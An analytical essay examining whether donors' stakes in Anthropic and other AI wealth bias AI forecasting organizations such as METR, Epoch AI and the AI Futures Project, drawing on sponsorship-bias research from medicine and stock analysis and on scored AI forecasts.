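METR turns down gifts from people who work at frontier AI companies, but a donor can own part of such a company without working there. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports much of AI forecasting, were both early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Critics of AI forecasting have based several accusations on this wealth, but the accusations contradict one another about what the donors want.

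### What the donors hold

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it, a spokesman told the New York Times. He declined to name the nonprofit. The newspaper's report, reproduced in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, put the stake's value in the billions of dollars.

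The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, is an obvious candidate to have received the shares, but the latest tax return in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer. It lists total assets of $7.94 billion and charitable payments of $377 million. If Good Ventures received the shares, they should appear in the following year's return.

A nonprofit's legal type affects how much it must give away if it holds shares in an AI company. US law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5 percent of its investments each year, but some other kinds of nonprofit could keep the shares and give nothing. One critic puts the stake at $7.7 billion. A private foundation that held it would have to give away about $385 million more a year, slightly more than Good Ventures gave in all of 2024.

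Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. It is unclear how much of his stake he still owns. A 0.1 percent stake in Anthropic would be worth about $1.5 billion, enough to fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund for more than 35 years at $40 million a year.

Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It says any gains would give it more to spend "in scenarios when our work matters most". If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise just as more people need measurements of it, and if AI stalls, there will be less to measure. But Epoch AI also gains when investors become more optimistic about the technology it tracks. It doesn't disclose the size of these investments or name the companies. Anthropic has a rule that evaluators should own none of its shares, but the rule applies to groups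 that Anthropic gives inside access, and Epoch AI isn't one of them. Readers of Epoch AI's test results could still reasonably want to know whether it owns shares in the companies whose models it ranks.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) describes the company's charitable commitments using its stock market filing and estimates by TechCrunch. The table values all the commitments at $83 a share.

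| Source | Approximate value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company has contributed the shares but set no timetable for grants |
| Shares pledged by staff | $20 billion | Many staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company match for staff pledges | $46 billion | Up to three shares for each one pledged |
| Pledges by the seven founders | $112 billion | Not legally binding |

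The first three total about $136 billion, or 1.64 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the total by $1.64 billion. Anthropic's shares traded at about $95 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. That fall reduced the total by about $12 billion, more than 500 times the largest grant Epoch AI has received.

The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders would also keep much of their power after giving the shares away. According to the filing, a company they organized will hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder questions and no right to profits. A separate trust, however, can elect most of the board. A founder could therefore give away the pledged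 shares and still have a strong interest in how the public sees Anthropic.

OpenAI may add to this. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), its nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2026. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports a similar estimate of at least $37 billion from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) treats Berger's figure as a projection and concludes that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

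Forecasters may receive little of the money that Anthropic employees plan to give away. The company's first gifts from a separate $50 million commitment went to a food bank, a shelter and other local causes in the San Francisco area, and many employees who follow effective altruism may prefer malaria charities. But according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, groups that evaluate AI models are likely to be well placed to receive donations. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. It quotes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company.

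METR's rule excludes gifts that an employee directs to it. It is less clear how the rule applies when an employee gives to a pooled fund such as Longview Philanthropy, which already supports METR, and the fund's staff choose METR. An organization that wanted to keep such money out would have to ask its funders where their money came from.

New donors of this kind could also make an organization look more financially secure than it is. Suppose an institute gets a tenth of its income from each of ten Anthropic employees. Its concentration index is 0.1, the same as for any ten equal donors, but it would be 1 if the index counted sources of wealth instead of people. If Anthropic's shares lose half their value, all ten employees may halve their gifts at once. The money would still be safer than FTX's was. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody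 would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares if the AI industry collapsed.

### What a shareholder gains from a forecast

A forecast can affect the value of a donor's shares in two opposite ways. It can convince investors that AI products will soon be very powerful, which raises the price. It can also frighten customers or lead governments to restrict AI companies, which lowers it. The donor's gain is roughly:

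G = S × (u – d)

A donor's gain or loss from a forecast is the value of the stake multiplied by the net percentage change in the share price. If a forecast has one effect that raises the price by 0.3 percent and another that lowers it by 0.1 percent, a donor with a $7.7 billion stake gains $15.4 million. If the percentages are reversed, the donor loses $15.4 million. Regulation can raise or lower Anthropic's share price, because a rule that costs Anthropic's rivals more than it costs Anthropic might raise it.

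Each accusation against the donors depends on an assumption about these effects, or about how money reaches the forecasters.

| Accusation | Who makes it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rich donors manufactured the public's fear of AI | David Sacks, using Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research | People would worry much less without the groups these donors fund |
| METR can't judge Anthropic fairly and helps to spread alarm | Kevin Bass | METR's income depends on Anthropic's shares, and alarm raises their price |
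| Coefficient Giving refuses to fund a campaign to pause AI | Holly Elmore | A pause would lower the price, and the funder chooses grants accordingly |
| *AI 2027* helps AI companies attract investment | Various critics | Investors believe the scenario's fast progress and ignore its catastrophe |

Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of denying PauseAI US money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Bass thinks Anthropic's shareholders want alarm, while Elmore thinks they want to keep the most alarmed people quiet. These views are compatible only if some alarm helps Anthropic, for example by bringing in rules it can easily afford to follow, while demands for a pause hurt it. This is possible, but the critics would then need evidence about which grants support alarm that helps Anthropic and which support demands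 that hurt it, not just evidence that the donor owns shares.

Moskovitz's public statements don't fit either accusation well. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told the New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A shareholder who wanted the highest price would have been unlikely to say so that day. But this is limited evidence of his motives, because such statements are easy to make and he had already given up any personal profit from the stake.

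Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the document Anthropic filed to sell its shares mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". By his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it can't. Mowshowitz worries about AI himself and may have hoped for a starker document. But if Anthropic's leaders thought fear of extinction sold shares, they had every reason to emphasize it more to investors. Their choice suggests that the share price benefits from forecasts of fast progress but not from forecasts of disaster.

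The sums also make it unlikely that anyone buys forecasts to move the market. Coefficient Giving granted Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026. For the holder of a $7.7 billion stake in Anthropic to recover that amount, Epoch AI's work would have to raise the share price by about 0.3 percent, adding about $4.4 billion to the company's value. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 percent on their second day of trading, so nobody could detect an effect of that size.

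Someone who helped start Anthropic because he believed a careful company would make AI safer also has a personal reason to want that belief to be true, whatever the share price. He may find it easier to fund researchers who take the belief for granted than researchers who think Anthropic made the race worse. Moving his shares into a nonprofit doesn't remove this incentive.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

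In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Americans distrusted AI because of a campaign of "propaganda money". He called the supposed network behind it the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited as evidence Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had spent years mapping the groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that her map included hundreds of organizations. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a few effective altruist donors, chiefly Moskovitz, Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest source.

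Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy had published an appeal for more funders, admitting that it provided a large share of AI safety philanthropy and asking others to correct its blind spots.

Her $1 billion figure, however, covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, not just propaganda. Her map includes university laboratories and blogs as well as campaign groups. A grant for a technical experiment that few people outside the field will read about counts the same as a grant for advertising. The total is also too high if it includes money that Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund promised but never paid.

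Forecasting is a small part of it. By November 2025 Open Philanthropy's known awards to Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus came to about $51 million, or 5 percent of $1 billion. About a fifth of the $51 million was for Metaculus's general forecasting website. Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's best-known study, superforecasters were much less worried about AI than experts on the subject were. Open Philanthropy awarded the study a prize, which it would be unlikely to do if it were running a propaganda campaign.

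Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways other than philanthropy, so the gap is weak evidence that donors shaped American opinion. A better test is whether American opinion soured as the grants grew, and whether the public came to share the particular fears that the donors paid others to study. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the public had not come to share them. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than the extinction that donors fear.

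Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and that AI could also do great good. Adelstein called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics believed. He added that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious isn't an argument against it. He is right, and defenders of *The Limits to Growth* could have said the same about Aurelio Peccei. But this doesn't refute Weiss-Blatt's narrower claim that the movement grew from the top down, because an important cause can still owe its size to a few donors.

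### The claim that METR depends on Anthropic's shares

Bass published his accusation on September 14, 2026, soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed METR as an outside evaluator. He called his post an audit and asked Congress to investigate. According to Bass, Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where their value grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion and they became most of the foundation's portfolio. Bass said that Good Ventures provides nearly all the funding for a wider "Anthropic Network", whose members fund METR. He argued that METR therefore can't risk hurting Anthropic and is "on Anthropic's payroll".

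The first step is partly right. The New York Times later confirmed that the shares went to a nonprofit in early 2025 and were worth billions, but did not confirm that the nonprofit was Good Ventures. The foundation's total net assets were $7.76 billion in June 2024, months before the transfer, so their closeness to Bass's figure is a coincidence. If the foundation received the shares and its other assets kept their value, a $7.7 billion stake would be about half of its portfolio.

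Even then, Anthropic's failure would not ruin Good Ventures. With the assets it had in 2024, the foundation could keep giving at that year's rate for about 20 years. Its grantees might not get the larger budgets that a rising share price would bring, but Bass is wrong that they would be crippled or die.

The link to METR is the weakest step in the argument. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, and its largest known gift, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it does get free use of their models. In March 2026, six months before Bass's post, METR told Transformer that it had turned down donations in order to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality".

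METR still has an indirect connection to Anthropic, because Tallinn's fund supports METR and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. METR doesn't publish the sizes of the gifts it receives, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its income comes from people with Anthropic shares. Bass's accusation is unproven but possible, and METR could settle most of it by publishing those figures.

Bass's argument would apply better to Epoch AI, which gets nearly all of its listed donations from Coefficient Giving. If the shares are in Good Ventures, part of Epoch AI's future budget depends on them. Bass chose METR instead, probably because it was in the news.

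Bass also described the safety groups and Anthropic as a single community in which nobody can risk falling out with anyone else, but Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Bass's account of the social ties, which METR itself discloses and Gyges criticized two days later, is better supported.

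### Does *AI 2027* help companies raise money?

Critics of *AI 2027* make the opposite charge against the AI Futures Project. They argue that a story in which AI soon takes over most research work is free advertising for companies that need hundreds of billions of dollars to build data centers, because investors who believe it will want to buy shares before it comes true.

*AI 2027* could help companies raise money even if Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it as a warning. Investors would have to read it selectively, because AI wipes out humanity in one of its two endings, and anyone who believed that part too would have little reason to buy shares. But people do read scenarios this way. Readers of Herman Kahn's *The Year 2000* remembered his Standard World and forgot the alternatives.

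The dates count against the separate claim that anyone paid them to help. The scenario came out in April 2025, and the project's largest known grant, from Tallinn's fund, came later that year. Tallinn may well have chosen to reward a forecast he already found convincing, in which case his money didn't shape it. Some of the project's anonymous private donors may also own shares in AI companies. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares, which would have been an easier way to profit from OpenAI's growth.

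### The industry's part in the attacks

Some of the people who spread these accusations have financial interests. Sacks, who has long opposed regulating AI, came to the White House from the technology investment firm Craft Ventures. The firm did not respond when Roytburg asked for comment. Sacks brought Weiss-Blatt's research to a much larger audience. Roytburg's article is good evidence that he did this, but not that any company paid for the research or asked him to promote it.

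In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized the company, including Encode and the Midas Project, for information about their funding. This account relies on the recipients, who published what they had received. OpenAI was then fighting Elon Musk in court and said it wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. Whatever the lawyers intended, a small nonprofit that has to hire a lawyer to answer such questions has less time and money for its work.

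AI companies and their investors also fund both sides of the political fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supports AI safety laws. Public First Action has backed Bores, and Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave the group $40 million in 2026, more than twice METR's share of the Audacious Project's money. For critics who want to show that Anthropic pays to shape AI regulation, this donation, which the company itself announced, is better evidence than METR's list of donors.

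## Testing whether funding changes findings

A donor's shares or a client's business may give forecasters a reason to favor a particular conclusion, but neither proves that they did. Testing for that requires comparing the forecast with one funded by someone else, with what the same forecasters thought before they received the money, or with what happened.

### What each comparison can miss

Suppose five institutes funded by truck makers expect driverless trucks in 2036, on average, and five funded by insurers expect them in 2045. The funders could have influenced the forecasts, or they could have chosen institutes that already held those views. The insurers' institutes could be the biased ones, and nobody can tell from the gap which group is wrong until the trucks arrive.

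A change of view after a funder arrives is better evidence of influence because the forecaster is the same person, though events may also have changed that person's mind. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts moved toward later dates during 2025 and back toward earlier ones in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, a company that studied the team's forecasting models. Jaan Tallinn's fund gave the team's organization, the AI Futures Project, its largest known grant in 2025. If the grant had made the forecasts more alarming, one would expect the dates to move earlier that year, but they moved later. Still, new AI models kept appearing throughout the period, giving the team other reasons to change its forecasts, which could hide the grant's effect.

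Scoring a forecast against the outcome shows how wrong it was, but not why. An honest forecaster with a bad model can miss by as much as a corrupt one. To show that funding changed the findings, researchers would have to show that the funded forecasters' errors tend to favor the funder's interest more than other forecasters' errors do.

All of these tests examine questions that were asked, so they miss agenda influence, the effect of funders on which questions get asked. If nobody pays for a forecast about truck-stop towns, there is nothing to compare or score. An institute's forecasts could all be right even if its funders chose every subject. Researchers would have to study the questions themselves to detect this influence, for example by comparing the subjects an organization picks when it has general support with those it studies under contract.

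### Drug trials

The best measurements of sponsorship bias come from medicine, where researchers have run thousands of studies on similar questions and most of the studies list their funders. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

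| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 | Not given |

The risk ratio is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the same share among other studies. If 60% of other studies favor a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76% of sponsored studies do.

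Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. Sloppy methods therefore don't explain why their findings were more favorable. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship leads to favorable findings in ways the usual checks don't detect. For example, a company could test its drug against a weak competing drug.

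But companies also choose which products to test, and they may mostly pay for trials they expect to succeed. That would produce a ratio above 1 even if nobody distorted the findings. It does not explain the last row of the table as easily, where sponsored studies' conclusions fit their own results less well than other studies' conclusions do.

Newer evidence points in the same direction. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials funded wholly or partly by industry. Results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials that industry funded alone and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The difference is 12 percentage points, though the odds ratio of 2.9 makes it sound larger.

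Animal studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, gave mixed results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects where industry had not paid. A company may well want an honest answer at that stage, before it spends heavily on human trials. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favorable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, though a difference of that size could be chance. A sponsor's interest can evidently vary with the stage of research, and the written conclusions may be biased toward the sponsor even where the measurements are not.

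### Stock analysts

Stock analysts are closer to futurists than drug researchers are, since they forecast for a living. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter handles the sale, and the bank's analysts may then advise investors to buy. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found that, among companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, stocks recommended by the underwriter's analysts did worse afterwards than those recommended by analysts at other banks.

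Michaely and Womack also compared each bank's recommendations for companies it had taken public with its recommendations for companies a rival had taken public. The same banks tended to give better advice about the rivals' companies, so a lack of skill could not explain the poor recommendations. This test is rarely possible with forecasting organizations, because it would require one institute to answer many similar questions, some for a client with a stake in the answer and some for a client without one.

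Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols found in 1998 that analysts at underwriting banks gave more favorable recommendations and higher long-term growth forecasts than other analysts, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. Companies report earnings within months, which soon exposes an inflated earnings forecast, so it is safer to inflate a growth forecast for the next several years. If AI forecasters have a similar bias, it is more likely to be in their long-range predictions of dates and the wording of their summaries than in their predictions of next year's benchmark scores.

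These effect sizes do not apply to long-range forecasting, because calculating a risk ratio requires knowing which answer favors the funder. A drug maker wants its drug to work and a bank wants its client's shares to rise, but it is unclear which arrival date for powerful AI Coefficient Giving or Tallinn would prefer.

The samples are also far too small. A study would need about 125 forecasts in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 60 versus 76 percent. Perhaps a dozen organizations regularly forecast AI progress, and they read one another's work, so even a bias as strong as the one in medicine could go undetected.

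### Scoring the postwar forecasts

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight reviewers judge the hundred technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in *The Year 2000*. The reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Coefficient Giving reviewed the exercise in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from The Year 2000* and found the method reasonable. Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, since they had called all hundred innovations "very likely".

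About 80 percent of their forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to a sustained trend in computing. Falling costs let more people use and improve the technology, which lowered costs further.

Hudson's clients probably don't explain the low score. Defense agencies were among its main early customers, yet fewer than half of the defense forecasts were correct either. Forecasters had also done no better before contract institutes existed. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Specialists did no better in their own field than anyone else.

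The list is a poor test of sponsorship bias because every item predicts that something will be invented, so nearly every miss is too optimistic, regardless of who paid. A better test would need forecasts that could turn out either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

*The Limits to Growth* has done better in comparisons with later data. In 2008 Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared figures for 1970 to 2000 with three of the book's scenarios and found that the figures matched the standard run best. Gaya Herrington, who then worked at the accounting firm KPMG, repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and a later version of the model. Her closest matches were a scenario with twice the resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline.

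Neither comparison tests the warning that made the book famous. In the scenarios, population and industry grow for decades before they decline, and the decline falls mostly outside the years that Turner and Herrington could check. Kahn also expected decades of growth, so the same figures would support him. It isn't yet possible to tell from the data whether the Sussex group was right that the MIT team assumed too little technical progress, which is what a critic of the Club of Rome's motives would want to know.

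### Resolved questions about AI

AI forecasts can be checked much sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. The subjects of those 38 questions included AI, renewable energy, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress.

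The institute's later expert panel, LEAP, has repeated the mistake. Benjamin Todd sits on the panel and co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored several groups of forecasters, including himself, over 18 months. The table combines his results with those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

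| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
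| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error came from published AI researchers, not from any funder's grantees. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

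Forecasters were too cautious about some things, but Todd finds that most correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. He chose which forecasts to discuss, so his article is not a complete audit, but the misses in it are large and nearly all in one direction.

The forecasters' caution counts against the claim that philanthropists paid them to exaggerate AI, since Coefficient Giving funded the expert panel and the later analysis of the tournament. If the funding did encourage hype, the effect was too small to offset that caution.

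*AI 2027* erred the other way. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put actual progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put it at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Their largest numerical error was on how much the public would care about AI, though they wondered whether they had picked a bad survey to measure it. China had also not merged its AI projects, which it does in the scenario, and AI companies' security was weaker than the scenario describes. Revenue was higher than in the scenario, which has the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

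The authors assigned these grades themselves, and they dropped some older predictions from the list between the two reports. In April 2026 an outside count, *AI 2027 Tracker*, listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as impossible to test yet. A friendly grader and a hostile one could defend different scores from this count, because the scenario was 51 percent right if every prediction counts, 61 percent without the untestable ones, and 87 percent if the emerging ones are also excluded.

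The State of AI Report, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These results don't show that investors forecast worse than nonprofits, because the firm chose its own questions and could have scored higher with easier ones.

### Timelines by source of funding

The next table compares forecasts of when AI will match or beat people at most mental work, or at AI research.

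| Forecaster | Main funding | Date | Event | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 published AI researchers | Own employers; a philanthropically funded group ran the survey | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Same researchers | Same | October 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | Coefficient Giving pays for the panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
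| LEAP superforecasters | Same | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | Tallinn's fund and private donors | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Anthropic | Investors and customers | March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

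*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the researchers' forecasts. Anthropic gave its forecast in a submission to the White House. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecast.

The LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project give forecast dates more than 20 years apart, although donors close to effective altruism support both. The project's date is close to Anthropic's, even though the project wants AI development paused and Anthropic sells AI. A forecaster's source of funding is therefore a poor guide to the date it gives. Even so, different donors may each have backed people they agreed with.

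None of these groups is a clean control group. AI Impacts, which ran the researcher survey, has received grants from Open Philanthropy. The researchers it surveyed didn't depend on those grants for their salaries, but many work for AI companies or at universities that those companies fund.

A question's wording can change a forecast more than funding plausibly could. The first two rows of the table come from the same survey, yet the answers about tasks and occupations differ by 69 years. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. If two institutes with different funders had each used one of these wordings, critics would have had a convincing but false case for sponsorship bias.

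Each researcher in the survey gave three pairs of years and probabilities, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps also require judgment.

Conditions also change what a forecast date means. The LEAP experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80 percent chance. The unconditional median is the year by which the total probability reaches 50 percent, which happens when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 / 0.8). The experts put the conditional probability at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. A straight line between those points puts the unconditional median at about 2057, seven years later than the conditional median.

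The panel's members estimated when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which isn't exactly a forecast of AGI itself. A similar question caused confusion in the panel's first report, where members estimated what percentage of panelists would eventually pick each of three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. A panelist who answers 20 percent for rapid progress may think it has a one-in-five chance of happening, or may be sure that progress will be slower but that a fifth of the panel will pick the rapid scenario anyway. Readers complained that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and it corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

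FutureSearch's forecast comes closest to a matched comparison. Its forecasters adapted the AI Futures Project's models to estimate when AI would become a superhuman coder, and got later dates than the project had. One reason they gave was possible government intervention. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August 2026 that they had never been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for such intervention, and that some of them had assumed there would be none. Part of the gap may therefore come from the two teams answering slightly different questions.

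### Who takes part

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who choose to study AI may expect more from it than others do, which could make expert surveys too optimistic. Grace and colleagues checked for a different problem, that researchers with unusual views might be more likely to reply, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Neither point applies much to LEAP's superforecasters. Most of them earned that title by predicting geopolitical events, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and their skill may not extend to AI.

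Who takes part in a study also affects estimates of how much AI currently helps programmers. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported, on average, that AI made them four times as productive at coding, while a METR study measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. The gap may partly reflect a company's bias toward its own product, and the AI Futures Project thinks the employees probably overestimated. But METR also thought its own figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. The two groups may also have used different models for different work. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate that AI doubled coding productivity.

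Company staff also see models months before release, so their forecasts could differ from other people's because of inside information as well as self-interest. By Todd's account, company leaders were the only group that tended to be too optimistic over the past 18 months, and only slightly. A reader who heavily discounted their forecasts because of their financial interest would have done worse than one who added up to a year to those forecasts.

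### From short questions to long ones

A forecaster's accuracy on short-term questions is only weak evidence of accuracy on long-term ones when people who disagree about the distant future make similar predictions for the next year. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another expects it in 2050. The first gives AI an 80 percent chance of passing a certain test this year, and the second gives it a 70 percent chance. If AI passes, a reader who considered the two equally credible should favor the first by 8 to 7, a probability of about 53 percent.

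Ten independent successes of this kind would raise it to 79 percent, but the resolved AI questions are far from independent. One fast year in AI research can raise scores on every benchmark at once, so ten correct answers may provide little more evidence than one.

Real forecasters show the same overlap. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected AGI soon and those who expected it much later did about equally well at predicting AI's progress during 2025. Benchmarks also leave out most of what readers want to know about the long run. Wise found that older forecasts of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself, so skill at predicting AI's benchmark scores may not extend to predicting its effects on jobs or wars.

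The AI Futures Project found this limit in its own work. Its scenario had held up fairly well by August 2026, when the project updated its model. Even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Then METR published its study of Anthropic, which the project interpreted as implying a speedup of that size. The project moved its forecasts earlier, largely because of that one report, from which Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the project had gone somewhat too far and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent.

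The date in their new forecast is close, but the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies or governments agree to the pause the project is calling for, there will be no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.
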